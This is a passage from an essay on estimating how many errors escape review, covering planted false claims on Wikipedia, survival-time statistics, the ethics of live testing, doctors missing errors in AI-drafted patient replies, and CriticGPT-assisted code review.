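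| 24 to 48 hours | 19 | 1 | 18 (50%) |

Anderson, in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, gives the same study's median response time as 2 hours 15 minutes. A recount of the 18 finds gives nearly the same figure, 2 hours 20 minutes. Both figures cover only the half of the fibs that editors dealt with. More than half of all 36 fibs remained in place until the eighteenth find, at 45 hours 27 minutes. If that find had come three hours later, the test would have shown only that the median for all 36 was longer than 48 hours.

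The median correction time among corrected fibs also depends on when the tester stops. If Magnus had stopped after one hour, he would have seen six corrections with a median of 26 minutes. With the same editors and fibs, stopping after six hours would have given 14 corrections with a median of about an hour and a half. A short test can record only short correction times, so a fast median may reflect the test's length more than the editors' speed.

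Magnus gave every fib the same 48 hours, so the share still standing is a simple fraction. When claims are under observation for different lengths of time, the usual method is the *Kaplan-Meier estimate*:

S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here S is the share of claims still in place, and there is one bracket for each time editors removed claims. In each bracket, n is the number of claims in place and under observation just before the removal, and d is the number removed.

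Suppose a researcher follows ten false claims. Editors remove two on the first day. On the second day, the researcher corrects three others because they might harm someone, and stops observing them. On the fifth day, editors remove one of the remaining five. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still in place is 8/10 × 4/5, or 64%, which counts the three corrected claims only for the time they were under observation. Treating those three as survivors would give 70%, and leaving them out from the start would give 57%.

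The method assumes that the withdrawn claims would have lasted about as long as the others, which is doubtful here. Claims that worry the researcher probably worry editors too, so editors might have removed them sooner. If so, 64% is too high.

The last part of a survival estimate is often the least reliable because so few claims are left. Magnus's fib about David Hume wrestling with local sportsmen was one of the 18 that editors had not fixed by the deadline. Nearly four hours after the deadline, a vandal added obscene nonsense to the article. An editor removed it at once and flagged the fib two minutes later. If the other 17 fibs were gone by then, Hume's was the only one still under observation, and including it would cut the estimated share still standing from 50% to zero, wrongly implying that Wikipedia corrects everything within 52 hours.

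Extending the estimate beyond the test is no safer. Half of the fibs were removed in the first 48 hours. If removals continued at that average pace, half of the remainder would go every two days, and only about one fib would be left after eight more days. But only one of the 19 fibs that survived the first day was removed on the second, and at that pace, removing half of the remainder would take nearly two weeks. One removal is too few to give a reliable rate, but removals clearly slowed. Many editors check lists of recent changes, and a new sentence soon drops off those lists. The fibs that are easiest to spot also tend to be removed first.

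### Why the tests disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between Magnus and Kohs comes from their different observation windows. In Kohs's test, 63% of the claims stood for weeks or months, so 37% were removed sooner, which is close to the 36% removed within two days in Magnus's test. The tests used different articles and claims, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but both results fit a pattern in which editors remove about a third of such claims quickly and most of the rest stay up for a long time. Halavais's result doesn't fit this pattern, and the association effect is enough to explain why.

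Subtle false claims seem to have less of an advantage than one might expect. Editors took nearly eight hours to remove the claim that Hegel ran naked through a building chanting the Lord's Prayer. They left in the claims that the philosopher J.M.E. McTaggart owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose and that Jeremy Bentham had childhood dialogues with wisdom in the form of a tiger. Kohs's claim about volcanic rock is no subtler. These tests show that an outlandish claim can last, but they can't show how large the effect of subtlety is, because each is a single case and nobody rated the claims for plausibility beforehand.

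Traffic has a mixed effect on how quickly false claims are corrected. Anderson reports that corrections took about twice as long for a group of Magnus's articles that were not high-profile. But Kohs's claims remained after tens of thousands of views, and even people who edit a page can overlook errors in it. Magnus recounts how the journalist Dan Tynan added a harmless false fact to a technology executive's biography. Somebody removed it three months and nearly 200 edits later, though most of those editors had presumably come to change something else.

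These differences are a reason not to apply any of the rates to Wikipedia as a whole. Magnus says there is no reason to expect 36% on other topics. Philosophers' biographies have different contributors from articles on medicines or football clubs.

### Errors that nobody planted

In *Disinformation on the Web* (2016), Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec studied hoax articles that other people had already created. They measured how long the hoaxes lasted, how many views they received and how heavily other websites referred to them. Editors flagged roughly nine in ten within a day, but about one in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day therefore had roughly a one in ten chance of lasting more than a year.

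That is a much faster start than in Magnus's tests, but a whole article about something that doesn't exist is easier to spot than one false sentence in a good article. Volunteers also review new articles in a separate check that doesn't cover a sentence added to an existing article, such as one about Kant's poetry.

Like the count in Wikipedia's hoax guideline, these figures leave out hoaxes that nobody has exposed. Statisticians call this *truncation*. It differs from censoring, where a claim is in the data with a known minimum survival time. A list of exposed hoaxes drawn up in 2015 can include a hoax from 2014 only if it was exposed in less than two years, so the list misses the ones that lasted longer. An article about Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal deity, stood for almost ten years before editors exposed it, and any list drawn up during that time would have missed it. One in a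 hundred is therefore probably too low for the share of all hoaxes that last more than a year.

Natural errors can also share an author. On the Chinese Wikipedia, a user called Zhemao wrote 206 fake entries about medieval Russian history between 2019 and 2022. Once someone exposes such an author, the other entries are easy to find, so the 206 entries provide far fewer than 206 independent measurements of how well editors spot hoaxes.

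Citations of retracted papers avoid the truncation problem because a public record shows when each paper was retracted. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes a 2025 study, revised in 2026, in which Haohan Shi of Northwestern University and colleagues identified 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted papers. Editors had added just over half of them before the retraction and another fifth afterwards without warning readers. Just over a quarter mentioned the retraction. The problematic citations went uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted only corrections visible in the body of the article, so raising the problem on a discussion page did not affect the figure.

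A retraction doesn't always make the sentence that cites the paper false, so these citations are not quite the same as fibs. A 48-hour test would have found nearly all of them still in place, but it could not have shown how long they lasted. When a journal retracts a paper, the Wikipedia page that cites it doesn't change, so editors who watch for recent changes have nothing to notice. Magnus and Halavais tested only errors introduced by new edits, so the rates they found don't apply to statements that go out of date.

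### How slow corrections fill an encyclopedia with errors

The number of errors standing at any moment depends on how fast they arrive and how long they last:

errors standing = errors added per day × average survival time in days.

Suppose people add 100 false claims a day to a public source. Editors remove 90 of them after an hour and the other ten after a year. At a typical moment, the source contains about four of the claims that last an hour and 3,650 of those that last a year. The median survival time is one hour, but nearly all the errors a reader comes across will be ones that last a year.

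Anyone who copies the encyclopedia, for a training corpus or otherwise, copies that mixture. An audit on a particular day will mostly find long-lived errors. In 2005 reviewers for the journal *Nature* compared entries on scientific topics and found 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, against 123 in *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Such a count is a fair measure of what readers face, but it is little help in estimating how many errors editors had already caught. For this reason, Magnus argues that a count at one moment is incomplete.

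The results of a live test can also be used in a seeding estimate. Suppose editors correct 36% of planted false claims within two days, and someone confirms that editors also corrected 90 natural false claims from a particular week within two days of their being added. Then people added about 250 natural false claims that week, and about 160 were still uncorrected after two days. This estimate assumes that natural false claims are as easy to catch as Magnus's. His had no citations, but people who believe what they write may well add a source, even a poor one.

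### The dispute over testing in public

Testers who plant false claims in a live source know exactly how many they planted, so they can count the ones nobody caught, which a list of exposed hoaxes leaves out. They also test under real conditions, with millions of passing readers, which a laboratory can't easily reproduce. Magnus limited the harm by writing about dead philosophers, avoiding claims about their ideas, and removing whatever remained after two days.

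A live test can measure a false claim's full survival time only by leaving the claim up, and the longer it stays up, the more readers it can mislead. Claims removed within three hours mislead hardly anyone, but testers learn little from them about claims that last. Kohs learned more about long survival because he left false statements, including one about the human body, where readers would see them. Magnus's 48-hour limit protected readers but left half of his observations censored.

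Neither readers nor volunteer editors consent to these experiments, and the volunteers spend time removing the false claims, warning the person who planted them and checking whatever else that person has written. CommerceNet admired how quickly editors repaired Halavais's changes but still called his experiment a terrible idea. Silicon Valley Watcher's *a reader writes internet research ethics org appoints a wikipedia vandal* later carried a reader's complaint that the Association of Internet Researchers, which presents itself as an authority on research ethics, had made Halavais a vice-president.

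Removal can also go wrong. When Kohs tried to undo his own work, an administrator blocked his account after he fixed eight of the 30 articles. Another editor then began restoring the falsehoods, reasoning that a blocked user's edits should be reverted on sight. Removing a false claim from Wikipedia also leaves copies elsewhere. Wikipedia's article on its own reliability describes a made-up nickname for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that stayed on Wikipedia for six years and spread to other websites, newspapers and books. Once a newspaper has repeated a false claim, an honest editor can cite the newspaper as evidence for it.

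These objections peaked in March 2010 over Privatemusings's Wikiversity page on ethical breaching experiments. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, blocked Privatemusings, and contributors then argued about whether he had the authority to do so and whether discussing such experiments was the same as organising them. The page raised a fair question, since people can hardly agree on ethical limits for a practice they may not discuss. But it also invited suggestions for fabrications on a project whose members had not agreed to be tested, which Wikipedia's editors understandably took as a threat.

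A similar dispute broke out in 2021 over the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota had sent its maintainers a few deliberately flawed changes to see whether reviewers would accept them. They said they had stepped in before any flaw could enter the code. The university's ethics board had decided that this was not research on people. The maintainers, whose judgement was being tested, disagreed. In April 2021, after the same research group sent more doubtful changes, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

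Developers then had to re-examine 435 earlier contributions from people at the university, because they no longer knew which to trust. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing, and later changes had already fixed another 25. Most of the remainder no longer mattered. The board also said reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid change in the experiment.

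At least 64 of the 435 contributions, or about 15%, had contained mistakes that nobody planted and that got through review. The developers learned more about escaped errors from the second review than they could have from a handful of planted flaws. However, contributions from one university are not a random sample of the kernel, and the developers had not volunteered for the work.

The kernel's leaders could have agreed to a test in advance without telling each reviewer when it would happen, much as companies hire people to attack their own computer systems. Wikipedia has no obvious equivalent, because its editors could vote to accept occasional tests and post a standing notice, but they can't consent on behalf of a reader who looks up inflammation. The case for live planting on Wikipedia therefore seems weak when researchers could use another method, and Wikipedia's unusually complete records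 make other methods possible for most questions.

### Private copies, holding queues and old edits

In the simplest safe design, a researcher copies a set of articles to a closed website, plants false claims in them, and recruits experienced Wikipedia editors to review the articles. The public never sees the claims, and the researcher can delete the site afterwards. This measures how well an editor spots a false sentence while reading the article, but not how long the sentence would stay on the real site before such an editor read it. Adding a simulated list of recent changes, with the planted claims scattered among real edits, would make the test more like patrollers' actual work.

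Another design is possible on some Wikipedias, where the software can hide new edits from readers until a trusted editor approves them. Chau Tran and colleagues studied this software on 17 language editions, though they planted no false claims. Bayer quotes their conclusion that it was very effective at keeping low-quality contributions out of sight, with little evidence that it discouraged people from contributing. With the reviewers' agreement, a researcher could put false claims in the queue and have the software withhold them even if a reviewer approved them. This would protect readers from the false claims but still take up reviewers' time. Test edits would also delay real ones on the Russian Wikipedia, where an edit from an unregistered user already waited a median of more than 13 days in 2023. The design works only where the software hides unapproved edits, which it doesn't do on every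 edition that uses it.

Old edits are probably the best source of survival times. Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, so a researcher can randomly sample edits from, say, one week two years ago and have experts check which ones introduced a false claim. The page histories then show when each claim disappeared. Suppose the experts check 2,000 edits and find 40 false claims. Editors removed 22 of them within two days and six more later, but 12 are still in the articles. The survival times of those 12 are censored at two years instead of 48 hours, and the researcher can correct the claims immediately.

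The researcher has to draw this sample from past edits rather than from errors still in the encyclopedia today. In the example with 100 false claims a day, a search of the current encyclopedia would find almost only the claims that take a long time to be removed, and the researcher would conclude that editors rarely catch errors quickly. Sampling old edits also finds errors that nobody has noticed before, which a list of exposed hoaxes leaves out.

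Expert review takes a lot of time, and the experts will miss some false claims too, probably the ones that last longest. When Wikipedia editors catch a hoax, they usually delete the whole page, which removes its history from public view. A researcher who samples only surviving pages will miss many of the hoaxes that editors caught, so the sample needs to include deleted pages, with help from an administrator who can still read them.

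## Measuring what people miss in AI-generated text

More than 100 health systems use AI to help doctors answer patients' online messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, which the doctor can send, edit or discard. Planting errors in real replies would be worse than planting false claims in Wikipedia, because a patient might act on a wrong answer the same day. Researchers can avoid this risk by planting the errors in a simulated inbox, where nothing the doctor sends reaches a patient.

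### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues ran such a test in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors:

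- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four faulty AI-generated drafts. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft.

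The four errors seem to have been about equally hard to catch, which is surprising given how different they are. Twenty physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts, making 80 judgements, so a miss rate of two thirds means 53 or 54 misses. Thirteen misses per draft already account for 52 of those. Medical Economics reports that five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis, so 15 did not. Physicians therefore missed a misspelled drug name nearly as often as they missed a condition that put a child in danger.

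The researchers scored the replies the physicians sent, so they couldn't tell which errors the physicians had noticed. A physician might have spotted the misspelling and thought it harmless, or cut a wrong sentence only because the reply was too long. Counting uncorrected errors is the right way to measure how many reach patients. Someone who wants to train doctors would also need to know whether they missed an error or saw it and left it in.

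Of the 20 physicians, seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited it without correcting the error.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in real-world pilots seldom used the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Doctors may therefore be less willing to send an unedited draft to a real patient than they were in the simulation. But the pilots don't show that doctors catch more errors in practice, because an edited draft can still be wrong.

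The simulation could also have overstated how well physicians catch errors. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, and if real drafts are wrong less often, the low-prevalence effect seen in visual search would lead doctors to miss a larger share of errors. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these influences, so the miss rate in a working clinic could be higher or lower than two thirds.

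The physicians' own opinions were a poor guide to the drafts' safety. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 20 physicians (75%) agreed that the drafts were safe to use. But 19 of the 20 had sent at least one faulty reply, so at least 14 physicians called the drafts safe after sending a faulty one.

### From a miss rate to a number of faulty messages

A clinic cares less about the miss rate than about how many faulty messages go out. The calculation is

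faulty messages sent = drafts used × share of drafts with an error × miss rate.

If doctors use 1,000 drafts and 5% are wrong, that makes 50 faulty drafts. If the doctors miss two thirds of those, about 33 go out to patients.

If the 80 judgements were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate (53 of 80) would run from 55% to 76%. But each physician made four of them, and a careful physician probably does better on all four. If the correlation between one physician's results were 0.2, the 80 judgements would carry about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 53% and 78%.

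The table applies that range to 1,000 drafts.

| Share of drafts with an error | Faulty drafts | Faulty messages sent | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 5–8 |
| 5% | 50 | 33 | 26–39 |
| 10% | 100 | 67 | 53–78 |
| 30% | 300 | 200 | 158–234 |

Even the wider interval covers only chance differences between physicians. It doesn't account for the choice of drafts, and the errors in another four might have been much easier or harder to catch. We can't estimate that variation from these four because their miss rates happened to be so similar. Another test should therefore add new faulty drafts before adding more physicians.

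For most clinics, though, the share of drafts with an error is more uncertain than the miss rate. The interval for the miss rate changes the estimated number of missed errors by about a fifth in either direction, while raising the share of drafts with an error from 1% to 10% multiplies the estimate by ten.

Published error rates vary widely and depend on who counts the errors. For example, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion study of three commercial AI *scribes*, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. In that study, 31.3% of 565 notes contained at least one verified failure. The figure falls to 24.8% if invented dates and identity details are excluded, since a real patient record would have supplied the correct ones.

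In that companion study, *One note in three* (2026), a strict panel reviewed suspected errors and accepted 24.6% of the fabrications but only 6.1% of the omissions. If it had accepted both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest class of error. The panel may have been right to reject so many, since a good note leaves out a lot. But a clinic that uses the study's error rate also adopts the panel's view of what a note must contain.

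Some error rates leave out escaped errors. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a software project written entirely by AI and found that 15 of 105 coding episodes (14.3%) introduced genuine errors. Four of the 15 involved the code itself, and the rest concerned its tests. All of these errors were found and corrected before the code entered the project's permanent record, so the 14.3% doesn't include any that nobody found.

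Such a rate counts only the errors that doctors caught, so multiplying it by the miss rate underestimates how many went out. Suppose a clinic's doctors correct 17 faulty drafts out of 1,000. At a detection rate of one third, they missed two for every one they caught, so about 34 faulty messages went out, or roughly 19 to 60 using the interval above. If the clinic instead took 1.7% as the total error rate and multiplied by two thirds, it would get only about 11. The estimate of 34 doesn't require knowing the true error rate, but it does assume that the clinic's doctors catch errors about as often as Biro's did.

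All of these counts weight a misspelling the same as a missed emergency. A clinic that wants to know how many patients are at risk should run the calculation separately for dangerous errors, and test its doctors with more than two such errors.

### When reviewers know that an AI did the work

Believing that work came from an AI may make reviewers less likely to correct its mistakes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong, since the work deserved 8 in half of the scenarios and 2 in the other half. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the score came from a colleague or from an AI system, then measured how far the teachers' own scores were from the fair ones.

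When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair score. Those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away, about 14% farther. After adjusting for subject, county, experience and other characteristics, the estimated difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.50 points, or 8% to 36%.

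The adjustment raised the difference by half, which is a little concerning because random assignment should have made the two groups much alike. But the unadjusted difference is in the same direction and well within the interval. There is probably an effect, but 22% is a rough estimate.

When the proposed score was too lenient, the gap was slightly smaller under the AI label, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, which includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, so this result alone is too imprecise to show that the label makes no difference for lenient scores. A combined analysis did find that the label mattered more for harsh scores.

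Goulas and colleagues suggest, on weaker evidence, that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence. They attribute much of the effect to higher ratings of the AI's ability, but teachers rated human graders as more able in both scenarios. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, and the researchers call the analysis suggestive.

This experiment doesn't justify raising the doctors' miss rate by 22%. The teachers had a list of which answers were right and wrong, so they could easily work out the fair score. The experiment mainly tested whether they would overrule a score, rather than whether they could see that it was wrong. The average gap of 1.5 points is also ambiguous, because every teacher may have moved halfway to the fair score, or half may have moved all the way while the others left the 5 unchanged.

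People don't always defer to AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average in an experiment, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Reviewers who give AI too little weight may catch more of its mistakes, but they will also reject more of its correct answers.

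An editor who plants errors should therefore keep the usual label on the test copies. If the briefings normally arrive as AI drafts but the editor says a colleague wrote the test copies, reviewers may correct them more readily than usual.

### Omissions and misheard words

The ketoacidosis draft was wrong mainly because of what it left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that no one can find such errors by reviewing the text. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in a draft points to a precedent that is missing from it. On this view, finding the omission requires redoing the work the AI was supposed to do.

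The doctors' results suggest this argument is overstated. Fox and colleagues report that the doctors caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, between a quarter and a third of each. A doctor who knows the signs of ketoacidosis can tell that a reply about stomach viruses leaves something out. A lawyer who knows the field may likewise notice that the leading case is missing. The argument is much more convincing when the missing fact is in a file the reviewer hasn't opened, because expertise doesn't help there.

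Many people expect omissions to be harder to catch than hallucinations (details the AI made up). *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* simply asserts this. It seems plausible, and Biro's study is too small to refute it. If two of the four drafts were omissions, each type of error got only 40 judgements, and chance could easily hide a true difference of 20 percentage points.

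*From Process to Evidence* also objects to using statistics here at all. It argues that the share of relevant documents found is well defined when searching a fixed set, whereas a generated document is a single piece of writing, so a judgement about one doesn't carry over to others. This is a fair warning against using a miss rate to vouch for a particular legal brief. But a firm that has reviewed 500 drafts from one system also has a fixed set of documents, and it can sensibly ask how many still contain errors.

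Reviewers sometimes do far better than Biro's physicians. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites earlier work in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. About one in eight remained, compared with two in three for the faulty message drafts. The tasks were quite different, since a misheard word often makes its sentence nonsensical, and a reviewer who was present may remember what was said. This difference is a good reason not to quote two thirds as the general share of AI errors that people miss.

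Reviewers can also miss an error because they don't know the AI changed that part of the text. Maxim Topaz, who leads a team developing AI for healthcare at Columbia University, told Fortune (2026) that a tool he used to polish his papers had inserted a fabricated source into one of them. He learned of it when the journal asked about the reference. Someone checking grammar changes has little reason to look up the references again. We know about this case only because the journal asked, so it doesn't show how often such references go unnoticed.

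### Inserted and natural bugs at OpenAI

Biro's study tested physicians on only four errors. An older experiment at OpenAI used many more and compared errors that people had inserted with errors that an AI had made on its own.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid contractors. If contractors overlook an error and rate the answer highly, the training can reward the model for that error. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied whether an AI critic could help contractors catch more errors. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on faults in computer code, and tested it on two sets of bugs.

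Contractors created the inserted bugs by adding subtle mistakes to code that ChatGPT had written, and they explained each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers gave them access to an AI critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. For the natural bugs, the researchers chose code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, where a contractor had already given a low rating and described a clear problem.

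The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, the programming language used, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. Contractors who compared the reviews of these bugs without knowing who wrote them preferred the models' reviews more than 80% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time when the bugs were natural.

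The researchers also paired contractors with CriticGPT, letting them keep, change or delete its comments. On the natural bugs, these teams wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, but more than people working alone.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. They point out that some people could surely have beaten the models. The contractors were a fair sample of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, not of the best programmers available.

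#### Why neither set gives the miss rate for natural bugs

The natural bugs were all real ChatGPT mistakes that someone had already caught, so a detection rate measured on them would probably be too high, as with errors reused from a corrections list. The researchers confirmed that these bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier for people to catch.

The inserted bugs had the opposite problem. Contractors chose them partly because an AI critic sometimes missed them, and both the models and the research team found them harder to spot. The true rate probably lies between the rates for the two sets if the errors nobody had caught resembled the inserted ones, but those errors could also have been harder to spot than either set.

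People may also insert different kinds of bugs from those an AI produces. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one analysis in which AI-written code shared common mistakes with human code, and another that identified ten bug patterns that differ from those in human code. A contractor who models inserted bugs on human mistakes could easily leave these patterns out. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs were quite unlike ChatGPT's natural errors, and suggest training a model to insert more typical ones.

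The difference affected CriticGPT, which was trained mostly on code with inserted bugs and learned to leave out many types of error that were rare in that set. Human reviewers who get regular feedback on planted errors might also learn to look for the kinds of error the editor tends to plant. The study did not test this, but an editor can reduce the risk by changing the mix of planted errors from time to time.

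Natural errors may be more realistic, but inserted bugs have a clear advantage in scoring, because a detection rate is of little use if scorers can't agree on what counts as a detection. Contractors agreed much more often about whether a review mentioned a bug when they knew exactly which bug to look for. Without a reference bug, they often disagreed about which of two reviews was better.

#### Rechecking "flawless" answers

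McAleese and colleagues then had CriticGPT comment on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the comment, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without AI comments, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

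The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that the critic exposed four times as many errors. The 6% is a share of all the answers rechecked, while the 24% is a share of only those where CriticGPT reported a problem. If CriticGPT reported a problem in a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter is 6% of the total, the same as without its help. The results show that the critic is good at choosing which answers to recheck, but not how many bad answers remained in the whole set.

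Comments from an early critic did not significantly help contractors on one task. McAleese and colleagues gave them pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one correct and one faulty, and 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The researchers had sampled many of ChatGPT's solutions to find pairs that would be hard to tell apart, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the faulty ones either.

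Later studies have planted errors to test AI reviewers working without human help. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best system caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports similar rates for the best systems in astrophysics and machine learning. These studies don't measure whether people have become better or worse at checking AI-written text since 2024.

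### How a detection rate goes out of date

OpenAI's contractors were checking code from a 2024 version of ChatGPT. If a clinic measures the share of AI errors its doctors catch and then switches to a newer AI, the old figure could mislead the clinic even if the doctors haven't changed.

Imagine that the old AI's 1,000 drafts contained 30 obvious errors, of which doctors caught half, and 20 subtle ones, of which they caught a tenth. They caught 17 of the 50 errors, or 34%, and 33 escaped. The new AI makes only four obvious errors but the same 20 subtle ones. The doctors now catch two of each kind, and 20 escape. If the clinic divides the four caught errors by the old catch rate of 34%, it will estimate a total of about 12 errors, of which eight escaped. The new AI is better, but the clinic would greatly overestimate the improvement.

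Separate detection rates for obvious and subtle errors would give the correct total of 24, but only if the doctors still catch each kind as often as before and the new AI doesn't make untested kinds of errors.

Errors in AI message drafts now seem to include kinds that Biro's study didn't cover. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (Patient Care Online, 2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, in which AI drafts often missed the clinical context. According to Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, the drafts also ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. But the two studies looked for different things, so they can't show that the errors have changed since 2025. The Dartmouth team also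 didn't measure how many of these faults doctors would miss.

The evidence of change is clearer for AI reviewers. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) compared how well models found security flaws in code in October 2024 and September 2025. GPT-4o was far worse at checking its own code in the first round, but all three models did well in the second. An AI reviewer's measured detection rate can therefore be badly out of date within a year.

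#### Whether reviewers relax

Human reviewers may become worse at catching errors as AI makes fewer of them. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. They call this *vigilance decrement*, a decline in attention during a long watch, like that of the SAGE radar operators. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't compare physicians who saw many faulty drafts with physicians who saw few. The high miss rate isn't evidence of a decline either, because the physicians may have been just as inattentive at the start.

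A test of the idea would need to be much larger than Biro's study, which had 80 judgements in total. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 67% to 80%, a researcher would need about 170 judgements of planted errors before the change and another 170 after it, even if the judgements were independent. A clinic could eventually collect enough judgements by planting one or two errors a month in every doctor's simulated inbox.

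Reviewers who already miss most errors can do only limited harm by becoming less careful. If doctors miss two thirds of 50 faulty drafts, 33 go out. If a better AI produces 40 faulty drafts and the doctors relax until they miss five sixths of them, 33 still go out. But the miss rate can't rise above 100%, so once the AI produces fewer than 33 faulty drafts, fewer must go out. Relaxing can do much more harm where reviewers have been catching most errors. If they now miss one error in eight, as in the speech-recognition notes, up to eight times as many could escape.

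#### Whether fluent errors are harder to see

Two cases give conflicting evidence for the common claim that AI errors are hard to spot because the writing is so smooth. Errors in the speech-recognition notes tend to disrupt the sentence, and reviewers removed most of them, which fits the claim. The misspelled drug name doesn't fit, since it was the least fluent of Biro's four errors and doctors missed it about as often as the others. Neither case is a fair test, because the errors differed in much more than their fluency.

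In a proper test of whether smooth writing hides errors, reviewers would be randomly assigned to read either a smooth or a clumsy version of the same false claim. If they caught the clumsy version more often, a detection rate measured on an older, clumsier AI would be too high for its successor. Until someone runs that test on the kind of text in question, it is safer to measure the rate again whenever the AI changes than to guess how to adjust the old one.

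## Using AI reviewers to estimate what human reviewers missed

An editor can ask an AI system to check work that people have already approved. Any real error it finds has escaped human review, so the system serves as a second auditor. It is also cheap enough to run on every briefing instead of a sample. But some of its reports will be false alarms, and it will miss some errors, so the number of reports can't be used as the number of escaped errors.

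### Correcting the number of reports

The correction takes three steps:

1. Run the checker over everything that people have passed, merge duplicate reports, and count the rest.
2. Ask experts to check a random sample of the reports, which gives the checker's precision.
3. Plant errors in copies of the same material and run the checker on those, which gives its detection rate.

Multiplying the number of reports, R, by the precision, p, gives the number of real errors the checker found. If it found a share d of all the errors present, the total is

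N = R × p / d.

With 500 reports and a precision of 0.8, the checker found about 400 real errors. At a detection rate of 0.6, the total is 400/0.6, or about 667 errors. The human reviewers missed all of these, and the checker missed about 267 of them.

The planted errors measure the checker's detection rate, not the reviewers'. To calculate the reviewers' rate, the editor also needs to know how many errors the reviewers had already corrected. If they had corrected 333, the briefings started with about 1,000 errors and the reviewers caught a third of them.

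The table shows how the total for 500 reports changes with the two rates.

| | Detection rate 0.4 | Detection rate 0.6 | Detection rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision 0.7 | 875 | 583 | 438 |
| Precision 0.8 | 1,000 | 667 | 500 |
| Precision 0.9 | 1,125 | 750 | 563 |

False alarms make the number of reports too high and misses make it too low, so the two cancel out when their rates are equal. As with human reviewers, a mistake about the detection rate distorts the estimate more when that rate is low.

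Sampling error also makes the estimate uncertain. If the experts confirmed 80 of 100 sampled reports and the checker caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% range for the total is roughly 520 to 850. Having the experts check all 500 reports would barely narrow this range, but planting 200 errors instead of 50 would narrow it to about 570 to 770.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 published AI papers drawn at random from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. They measured the checker's precision and detection rate, but published the number of errors it reported without adjusting for either.

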